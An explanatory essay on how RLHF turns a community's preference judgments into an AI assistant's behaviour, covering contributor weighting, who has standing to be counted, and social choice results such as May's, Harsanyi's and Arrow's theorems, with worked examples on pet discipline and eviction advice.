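# Whose values an AI trained on a community's preferences should serve, and how to weight the contributors

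## How a community's judgments train a model, and where weights enter

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that its developer first trains to continue text and then adjusts so that its answers suit people. Developers rely heavily on human judgments for this adjustment. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A contributor is anyone whose judgments shape the system in this way, whether a paid rater, a volunteer, a user or a survey participant.

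Contributors often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a case in which a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer stated that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other listed some acceptable ways. The people comparing the answers disagreed about which was better. An assistant trained on their choices will lean one way or the other the next time somebody asks, even if nobody at the company developing it has thought about which way it should lean.

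Such splits are common. The pet question comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs with four judges for each pair. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five judges per pair, the figure was 24%. Researchers who ask whose judgments should prevail when judges disagree draw on machine learning, survey statistics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

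### From comparisons to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers record which of two or more answers a contributor judged better. They use these records, called preference data, to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Then they train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

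Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In words, the chance that a contributor picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. With r(A) for the score of A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P(chosen over rejected), and training lowers the sum of the penalties. For a single pair considered alone, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of choices for A to choices for B. If seven of ten contributors pick A, the gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

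A real reward model must also score questions and answers that no contributor saw. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) therefore separate the problem of extending known preferences to new answers from the problem of combining the preferences of people who disagree. They wrote that RLHF research had focused almost exclusively on the first problem.

The last step can turn a split among contributors into an assistant that nearly always gives the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version of training in which the assistant's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose both pet answers start out equally likely and seven of ten contributors prefer A.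 With β = 1, the assistant gives A 70% of the time. With β = 3, it gives A 93% of the time and B, which three of the ten preferred, only 7%.

### Training from written principles

Developers can also start from a written list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A language model drafts an answer, the procedure draws a principle from the list, and the model revises the draft to fit that principle. After several rounds, the final version becomes training material. Separately, a model receives a question, two answers labelled A and B, and some of the principles. The developer records the probability that the model outputs "A" or "B" and uses these probabilities in place of human choices to train a reward model.

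On this route the disagreement over the pet comes up earlier, when someone decides whether the list should contain a principle against cruelty to animals, a principle in favour of answering what the user asked, or both. The people who write the list hold most of the power. They can also give an idea more weight by repeating it. If the procedure draws every principle with the same chance, two principles that express one idea in different words are together drawn twice as often as a single one. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer still has to decide who has input on the list, and that the makers of the first such list described their drafting as "fairly ad-hoc".

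### Four points at which weight enters

A contributor's weight is the number by which their judgments are multiplied before everyone's are combined. Every contributor has a weight, even if nobody writes it down.

A developer first sets contributors' weights by choosing whom to admit, since anyone it never asks, or later removes, has weight zero. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic invited US workers from the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk and then reviewed the most prolific, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a list of those they wanted to go on working with. They did not filter anyone for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, and later measured that agreement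 at about 63%. They also excluded every comparison in which a worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which gave those comparisons zero weight.

A person's weight also depends on how many judgments they give. The Bradley–Terry sum adds a penalty for each comparison regardless of who made it, so a person with fifty comparisons has fifty times the weight of a person with one. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that different pools of annotators have different preferences, and that the scores depend on who judges which pairs.

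The developer can also put an explicit multiplier into the training loss:

loss = −Σ w(i) × log P(chosen over rejected in comparison i)

Recent work on such multipliers is mostly about data quality. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies them to reward models because preference data is noisy, comes from diverse sources and often relies on judgments by language models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how a reward model would respond to extra weight on each training pair, then sets a weight for each pair so that retraining removes a reliance on surface cues. Both papers assign weights to pieces of data, but a weight shared by all of one person's comparisons is in effect a weight on that person.

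Even with equal weights, the result depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that combines people's judgments. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. A Borda count, which awards points by rank, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, puts B first.

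Reward models contain a rule of this kind too. Under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers as a Borda count would. But Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace the choices on each pair with the majority verdict, and the ranking then depends on how many majority contests each answer wins. If five contributors split 3–2 on a pair, the two in the minority hold two fifths of the weight on that pair before this step and none after it.

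### Ten busy contributors and ninety occasional ones

Suppose 100 contributors judge pairs like the pet answers, where A always rejects physical discipline and B always lists methods. Ten busy contributors make 91 comparisons each and ninety occasional ones make one each, so the busy ten supply 910 of the 1,000 comparisons. They choose A in 80% of theirs, or 728 times. Of the ninety, 36 choose A.

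If every comparison counts once, A is chosen in 728 + 36 = 764 of the 1,000 comparisons. Dividing the weight of each comparison by the number its contributor made gives every person a total weight of 1. Each comparison from a busy contributor then has weight 1/91, and each comparison from an occasional contributor keeps weight 1. The ten busy contributors now add 8 to A's total and the ninety occasional ones add 36, so A gets 44 out of 100.

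| | Every comparison counts once | Every person counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight held by the busy ten | 91% | 10% |
| Weighted share of choices for A | 76.4% | 44% |
| Fitted gap, r(A) − r(B) | +1.17 | −0.24 |
| How often the trained assistant gives A (β = 3, equal start) | 97% | 33% |

Contributors' opinions are the same in both columns. The left-hand column shows the result when a developer applies no weighting, so a dataset that people call unweighted already weights contributors by how active they are. The shift in A's share equals the drop in the busy group's share of weight (from 0.91 to 0.10, or 0.81) times the difference between the two groups' rates of choosing A (40 points), which is 32.4 points. If busy and occasional contributors chose A at the same rate, the division would not change A's share.

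Real datasets can be about this lopsided. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) studied crowd workers on three image-annotation datasets and found that the most active fifth did between 88.9% and 91.8% of the work. More than 13,500 volunteers built the dataset released in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of it. The site rewarded completed tasks with points and places on a leaderboard. Voting was less lopsided on *3D Arena* (2025), a public site where visitors vote on AI-generated 3D objects. The median user had cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2, with 3.7% of users above 50.

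Dividing by volume makes an occasional contributor's misclick count as much as 91 careful judgments from a busy one. It also equalises only each person's total weight, so when a busy and an occasional contributor judge the same pair, the occasional one's judgment counts 91 times as much. A developer who wants people to count equally on each question has to equalise the weights separately for each question.

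### Weight and influence

A contributor's or group's influence is how much the result would change if someone removed or altered their judgments. In the left-hand column of the table, every comparison has weight 1, but removing one choice for B moves the fitted gap by about 1/236, and removing one for A moves it by about 1/764. The rarer choice therefore has more than three times the influence at the same weight. Weight doesn't determine a group's influence either. Removing the busy ten lowers A's share from 76.4% to 40%, but if the ninety had also chosen A 80% of the time, removing the ten would leave the share at 80%, even though the ten have 91% of the weight. In a 4–1 majority vote, removing any one person leaves the verdict unchanged.

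Retraining a large reward model once for each contributor would take too much computation, so researchers estimate influence. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) define influence as the rate at which the fitted model changes when the weight on one comparison changes slightly. They measure the effect on a validation set, which is a separate batch of comparisons. In one experiment they altered 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 comparisons so that the longer answer won, and their estimates identified the altered labels better than the other methods they tried. On the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. Which judgments are flagged depends on the validation set. The one for the length experiment consisted of helpful answers that were also short, and a set that favoured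 long answers would presumably have flagged other people's judgments. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) had already applied influence functions to the people who supply labels, which is closer to what a community would want to know.

### Error and disagreement in values

Whether unequal weights make sense depends partly on why contributors disagree. If two people disagree about whether a calculation is correct, one of them is wrong, and the point of combining judgments is to find the right answer. If each contributor is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. When some contributors are more reliable than others, giving them more weight can improve accuracy further. If people disagree about how much an animal's pain matters, collecting more judgments only gives a more exact measure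 of the split. Even if such questions have right answers, we have no answer key for checking how reliable each contributor is. Many disagreements are of both kinds. People who disagree about hitting a dog may disagree about the factual question of whether it changes the dog's behaviour and the moral question of whether the owner may do it.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate errors from legitimate variation by the reason behind a judgment. Errors come from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and better training and clearer guidelines reduce them. Legitimate variation comes from ambiguity and from differences between people, and Xu and Plank want datasets to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by hand and found that factors such as an answer's length or complexity, or an underspecified question, influenced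 more than 75% of them. The researchers relied on their own reading of the examples and agreed with one another only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of these disagreements concern length and format, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how often people disagree about morals.

Standard training does not distinguish contributors who hold different values from those who judge unreliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the usual model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common refinement gives each annotator a number for how closely their choices track the shared scores, so a contributor with different but consistent values looks unreliable.

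*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the recorded choice reflects the true preference rather than its opposite. At w = 1/2 the comparison carries no information, and below 1/2 it counts as evidence for the answer the contributor rejected. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises the minority that do not fit with them. This is sensible for misclicks, but on the pet question it could turn a minority's moral view into evidence for the majority's.

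Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no opinion on what they are asked and answer because the task requires it, so some judgments reflect neither error nor values. They propose testing whether a person answers equivalent questions consistently. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A change this large means that the excluded people judged differently from the rest, but it does not establish that the remaining verdicts are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests also miss differences in how people interpret a question. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes, and so does a person who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Reweighting those two people would not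 help, because they are answering different questions, and the developer has to write a clearer one.

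## Who has a claim to be counted

A developer needs to know which people should have any weight before it can choose between equal and unequal weights. Those people have standing, which is a claim to have one's interests or judgments counted. A person can have interests without having judgments. A baby, for example, has interests that a decision can harm but no judgments that anyone could collect.

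Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers who want an AI to follow society's moral views must first decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A vote can't make these decisions for them, because whoever organises a vote on standing has already decided who may vote, what question to put to them and how to count their answers. The AI can't make them either, because it would have to start from a population and a method that the designers had picked. Designers who program a moral theory directly must still decide whether, for example, future generations count. A developer could let a first group revise the list of people with standing, but the revised list would depend on who was in the first group.

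### Candidates for the target population

The target population is the people the contributors should stand for, and it can be far larger than the group of contributors. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect. If a developer cannot ask them all, it could draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to someone who may delegate it again. Other starting points are possible, and each rests on a principle but handles at least one case badly.

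| Target population | Principle that would admit it | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| The raters | People who do the work should have a say in the product | A few dozen paid workers decide for millions of strangers |
| The users | People who use a tool should decide how it behaves | A landlord asks how to evict a tenant who never uses the assistant |
| The community that supplied the data | People should control what others make from their judgments | A forum's votes shape answers for people who would never join it |
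| Everyone affected | People should have a say in what affects their lives | A general-purpose assistant may affect almost anybody |
| The citizens of a state | People who share laws should settle common rules together | People in other countries use the same assistant |
| All humanity | Every person has equal moral worth | People elsewhere outvote a town on its own customs |
| Those who cannot take part | Interests count even if their holder cannot express them | Someone else must say what an infant or a dog needs, and may be wrong |

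These populations can have quite different opinions. At a workshop described in *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), the computer scientist Emma Pierson showed poll results in which experts and users of the assistant Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on the ratings of contrasting groups differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points in their scores for toxicity or emotional awareness.

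### One forum's votes, used worldwide

In a hypothetical forum, 1,000 landlords vote on answers to each other's questions. One member asks what to do about a tenant who is two months behind with the rent. Answer A is to start eviction as soon as the law allows, and answer B is to offer a repayment plan first. The members prefer A by 700 to 300. A developer trains an assistant on the forum's votes and releases it worldwide, and 30,000 landlords ask it the same question. Most are only curious, but the landlords who will act on the answer have 10,000 tenants who are behind with the rent. In this example, landlords everywhere split as the forum did, and 10% of those tenants prefer A.

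The forum's members never agreed to speak for these tenants. Whether the tenants have a claim to be heard depends on what gives anyone such a claim, which political theorists have debated in the case of elections. Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. The main alternative is the all-affected principle, which Robert Goodin defended in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011).

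1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, calls this a very basic intuition about what democracy is good for.
2. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, so the best way to give those interests a say is to give their holders a vote.
3. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Nobody can therefore draw up the list of voters by looking at whom the result affects.
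4. The list must instead include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect.
5. Including too many people does no harm. Those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will make no difference.

Goodin concludes that ideally everyone in the world should have a vote on everything.

The fifth step is weaker for reward models than for elections. Suppose 100 affected people prefer A by 70 to 30, and 900 people who choose at random are added. In a majority vote, the added people reverse the result about 9% of the time. They also reduce A's expected share from 70% to 52%, which lowers the score gap in a fitted Bradley–Terry model from 0.85 to 0.08. With the idealised training described earlier (β = 3), the assistant then gives A 56% of the time instead of 93%. People with nothing at stake also may not choose at random, and Goodin concedes that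 this is a worry with expatriates who still vote in their old country.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds it implausible to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He would include those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. Applied to a developer, this standard includes the tenants, because anyone who trains an assistant on landlords' votes can foresee that landlords will ask it about eviction. If landlords and tenants count equally, A gets 21,000 + 1,000 = 22,000 of 40,000 votes, or 55%, so the curious landlords outvote the tenants.

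### Only those subject to the decision

Being affected by a decision may not be enough to justify having a vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will affect all their lives, but none of them should have a vote on it.

Under the all-subjected principle, a person has a claim to a say only if the decision binds them. According to Goodin, a law binds you if it applies to you, you must obey it, and you face penalties if you don't. The argument is that whoever makes a binding decision claims authority over people, and that authority over adults is legitimate only if they share in exercising it. The rejected suitors have no claim under this principle because, although they are disappointed, nobody has ordered them to do anything.

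Almost nobody is subject to a chatbot in this sense. The landlords may ignore its advice, and tenancy law, not the chatbot, binds the tenants. So neither group has a claim under the principle, even though some tenants may lose their homes because of the assistant's answer. But if a city housing office decides to follow that answer in every case of unpaid rent, its tenants are subject to the answer and have a claim to a say in it. If they think as other tenants do, A's share among them is 10%.

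The principle that everyone subject to a law should have a say in it also has problems when applied to laws themselves. Tourists must obey the road rules of the country they drive in, but few people think they should vote on those rules. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the most credible account of what it is to be subject to a law. They suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected. Setting aside rules that are too broad, this seems right to me for assistants, because advice that millions of people follow can do as much harm as a command.

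### Weighting people by their stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, treat a person's claim to be counted as a matter of degree: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They define a stake as the difference a decision makes to a person's interests, understood as human flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake. People with no stake should get no power, and votes should be equal where stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election.

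They give three reasons. Equal power is disrespectful to people with much to lose if it puts them under the will of people who hardly care. People also have more control over their own lives when they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them. The third reason is a theorem. For a choice between A and B, give person i the weight

w(i) = |f(I(i, A)) − f(I(i, B))|

where I(i, A) measures how well A serves the person's interests and f is a function that can give priority to the badly off. If f is the square root, raising a landlord from 100 to 121 counts as much as raising a tenant from 4 to 9. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger sum of f-values.

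If a tenant's stake in the eviction question is five times a landlord's, the supporters of A have a total weight of 21,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 26,000, and the supporters of B have 9,000 + 5 × 9,000 = 54,000.

| Who counts | Share for A |
|---|---|
| The forum's members | 70% |
| Landlords and tenants equally | 55% |
| Landlords and tenants by stake | 32.5% |
| Tenants of a housing office that follows the assistant | 10% |

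One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this well would already know the best answer and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing what they prefer. The eviction case supports their reply. B wins as soon as a tenant's stake is more than 1.5 times a landlord's, so the developer doesn't need an exact figure.

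Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want weights proportional to how much a decision affects each person, but they object to building a theory of justice into the measure. People disagree about justice, and a weighting scheme that assumes one answer settles that question for them. They also complain that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give equal stakes to two equally well-off people whom a decision affects very unequally. That seems to me inconsistent with the formula, which gives the less affected person the smaller weight.

 

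Weighting people by their stakes can also favour the rich, since a landlord with 200 flats has more at stake in eviction policy than a landlord with one. Angell and Huseby answer that a gain in control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it, and that having a large sum of money at stake need not mean having a strong interest. They accept that some rich people will still have more influence than some poor people.

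### Those who cannot take part

Many of the 10,000 tenants have children, who would lose their homes too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a child's share of power to a trustee, whoever is most likely to take correct account of the child's interests. A's share depends on the choice of trustee. Suppose there are 8,000 of these children, each with the same stake as an adult tenant. If their parents cast the children's votes as they cast their own, A's share falls from 32.5% to 25%. If the developer spreads the children's votes evenly over all 40,000 adults, A's share rises to 40%, because most of those adults are landlords. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour parents as trustees for a particular child's short-term interests and the whole electorate for the main political issues.

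Trustees work less well for people who do not exist yet. Goodin imagines someone whose descendants have two children each for ten generations. He counts 256 descendants after 300 years (two to the tenth power is 1,024) and doubts that anyone could feel a parent's concern for so many strangers. He would protect future people by limiting what today's majority may decide. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people several generations away at all, though he admits that this goes against conventional wisdom.

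Limits on the AI's advice may be a suitable way to protect animals too. In the dispute over disciplining a pet, the dog has the most at stake but cannot compare two answers. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can have a vote, because democracy is about people's agency, and that some beings with interests are not agents. On that view, a developer would protect the dog by ruling out advice to hurt it, whatever the contributors prefer. Someone must still decide where to set that limit, and the dog cannot take part in that decision either.

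### Fair procedures and extrapolated wishes

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found that theory, many people would reasonably reject it, and building it in would impose it on them. Fair principles might come from values that many traditions already share, such as human rights; from a choice made behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position they will occupy; or from social choice.

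Behind the veil of ignorance, a person who might turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant would have reason to consider both. But someone must first decide whether the positions that person might occupy include those of tenants, children and animals. Gabriel's approach therefore still needs a way to decide who has standing. It also rests on the value that people deserve fair treatment despite their disagreements, although far more people accept that than accept any complete moral theory.

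In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed starting from all living humans instead. A very powerful AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Because everyone is included, no faction has a reason to fight for control of the AI. The proposal leaves out animals and future people, but humans who knew more might want to protect them.

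Baum's point applies here. If animals count only through human concern, they get only as much protection as extrapolated humans would choose to give, which may be less than they would get with standing of their own. Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, or how much people would still agree after it. For a developer working from forum votes, the proposal is mainly a reminder that people might choose differently if they knew more.

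### What a contributor's judgment is

Even after a developer has decided whom to count, the right weights depend on what the developer thinks a contributor's judgment represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways to interpret these judgments.

On the first, which he calls extension, contributors apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. The designers should then give weight to people who judge as they would. A developer who favours repayment plans could discard all 700 votes for A.

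On the second reading, judgments are evidence, and Coyne weights evidence about a right answer differently from evidence about what people think. If the developer wants to find out whether repayment plans recover more rent, it should favour contributors who are likely to know. If it wants to find out what landlords think, it needs a representative group of landlords and should keep the 70–30 split, because that split is what it is trying to measure. Checking whether contributors agree with one another makes sense only in the first case.

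On the third reading, contributors have authority. They act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it thinks those decisions are mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. The forum's landlords meet neither condition with respect to tenants, so on this reading their votes carry no authority over the worldwide assistant. Coyne doesn't settle how to combine the votes of a group that did qualify. Majority rule is a common default, but fairness to minorities may call for giving some groups extra weight.

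He concludes that developers should use different readings for different questions. Designers may decide on the assistant's tone, knowledgeable people should judge a medication dose, and a community's views should settle what counts as offensive there. For political controversies he recommends authority, and his example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks that refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is his least comfortable case, because a representative group could vote to have the assistant withhold a true answer.

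Mixing the readings can mislead the public. A developer that removes contributors for disagreeing with it and then presents the result as the public's decision shifts responsibility onto people who had no independent say. Coyne compares this to laundering.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to count

The arguments about standing mostly concern people's interests, while preference data records which answer they picked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. A preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it. One landlord may choose answer A out of greed, another because he believes repayment plans leave tenants deeper in debt, and a third because A is better written, but the data records the same choice for all three. People also hold values they cannot put on a single scale, so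 one score per answer may misdescribe what they care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with standards suited to its social role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on.

A defender of preference data can reply that comparisons still serve as evidence if the developer asks contributors which answer states the law correctly, or which one treats the tenant fairly, rather than which one they prefer. This meets part of the objection, but the developer has then chosen the standard by which contributors judge.

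Relying on people's preferences also protects them from others who claim to know their interests better than they do. This has a drawback when people have adapted to unfair treatment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position, a case they call particularly difficult.

Negotiated standards would only partly help with the eviction question. Landlords and tenants could probably agree that an assistant should state the law accurately and mention repayment plans, but they might well disagree about which course it should recommend first. The developer would then need to know who was entitled to take part in the negotiation, and how much each side's view should count if the talks failed.

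## Equal weight for every person

If landlords and tenants could not agree on a standard, the simplest rule would be to count everyone's view equally. Equal weight here means each person has the same total weight on each question, so people who contribute more lose the advantage they have in an unweighted dataset.

### Political equality

The usual argument for equal weight is political. People disagree about how an assistant should answer questions on eviction or on hitting a dog, and they all have to live with the result. A developer that gives one person twice the weight of another owes the second person a reason. On questions of value, the likely reasons (better morals, more wisdom) are as disputed as the question itself, and people given less weight have little reason to trust whoever graded them. Equal weight also protects people, because a developer can safely ignore the interests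 of anyone whose judgments barely affect the result.

The argument is weaker where people have very different amounts at stake, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes only where stakes are roughly equal. It is also weaker on factual questions, where a developer can check who tends to be right. Equal weight is therefore most plausible as a default, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depart from it.

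### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May showed what equal treatment requires when there are only two options. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets the problem up as follows. Each person reports +1 for a preference for x, −1 for a preference for y, or 0 for indifference. A rule turns the list of reports into a group result, which is also +1, −1 or 0. There are four conditions:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of reports.
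- **Anonymity:** if two people swap reports, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everybody reverses their report, the result reverses.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one person then moves towards x while nobody else moves, x wins.

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. By anonymity, only the number of each kind of report matters. When x and y have equal support, reversing every report leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But reversing every report must also reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. If some indifferent people then switch to x one at a time, the first switch breaks the tie in favour of x, and later ones keep x ahead.

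In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List classifies May's theorem as a procedural argument for majority rule, because it concerns the method's properties and not how often the majority is right. The theorem is not an independent argument for equal weight, because its anonymity condition already assumes it. If a developer gives each tenant five votes and each landlord one, then takes the weighted majority, the other three conditions still hold. The theorem also covers only rules that produce a win or a tie, so it does not cover an assistant that gives answer A 70% of the time because 70% of people prefer it, even though that assistant also treats everyone equally.

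### Harsanyi's sum of utilities

A majority vote takes no account of how much each person gains or loses. The economist John Harsanyi proposed adding up the gains and losses, and in 1955 he proved a theorem that supports this. Its premises are:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so a utility function u(i) can represent them.
2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
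3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that, apart from a constant, the group's utility is a weighted sum:

W = a(1)u(1) + a(2)u(2) + … + a(n)u(n)

These premises allow unequal coefficients, such as 100 for one person and 1 for everybody else. Equal coefficients come from a further premise of impartiality, under which the group's ranking stays the same if people trade places. Harsanyi had given a version of this premise in 1953, when he imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of turning out to be any of their members. Because the chances are equal, that person's expected utility is the plain average of everyone's utilities, so each person's utility has the same coefficient.

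The coefficients also have no meaning until someone fixes a common scale. Multiplying u(1) by ten and dividing a(1) by ten changes neither W nor the first person's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought there was no sensible way to fix such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, in his view, nobody can determine how much stronger one person's preference must be to make up for another's opposite preference.

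Even with a common scale, impartiality doesn't require adding utilities, because multiplying them also treats all people alike. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare, the rule that multiplies utilities, favors the first answer.

### Three or more options

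With three options, majority rule can fail to produce a ranking. If one person ranks the options A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority rule. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he set these conditions:

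- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. His condition against a dictator is much weaker than May's anonymity, so a developer can't avoid Arrow's result by giving some contributors more weight than others. The theorem still applies unless one person has all the power. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that the "will of the people" is incoherent. Others reply that a reasonable rule need not satisfy every condition.

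A reward model assigns each answer a number, so it always produces a ranking and must violate one of Arrow's other conditions. In practice, it usually violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stanford's textbook chapter describes a weaker version of this condition, in which the comparison of two options may depend both on how each person orders them and on how many other options that person places between them. The Borda count meets this weaker version and Arrow's remaining conditions.

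### Reward learning as a Borda count

The link between Borda and Bradley–Terry fitting, mentioned earlier, is a theorem with a short proof. Take a single question and suppose that developers draw the answers for comparison at random from some distribution D. Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of an answer is its average win rate:

Borda(y) = average over z drawn from D of P(y over z)

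The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true share for every pair, as if it had infinitely many comparisons. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives to others, and that a best fit with finite scores exists. Under these idealised conditions, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as their Borda scores do.

The main step is to ask what happens to the training loss when one answer's score r(y) changes slightly. At the best fit the loss has stopped falling, and the derivative is zero only if the win rate that the model predicts for y, averaged over opponents, equals the actual one:

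Borda(y) = average over z drawn from D of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C in that order and 49% rank them B, C, A. Everyone has equal weight, and each pair comes up equally often. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A averages 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 points per person, B averages 0.51 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49, and C averages 0.49.

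| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points per person | 1.02 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Fitted reward score, with A set to 0 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.80 |
| How often the trained assistant gives it (β = 3, equal start) | 10.5% | 88.5% | 1% |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fitted model scores B highest, although a majority puts A first. It predicts that people choose B over A 67% of the time, but only 49% do. The model gives each answer a single score, so everybody's preference for B over C also raises B's predicted share against A.

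If the developer first takes the majority verdict on each pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise majority votes each answer wins, and A comes first. The people, their opinions and their equal weights are the same in both cases, so the answer the assistant gives depends on a step that many developers treat as data cleaning.

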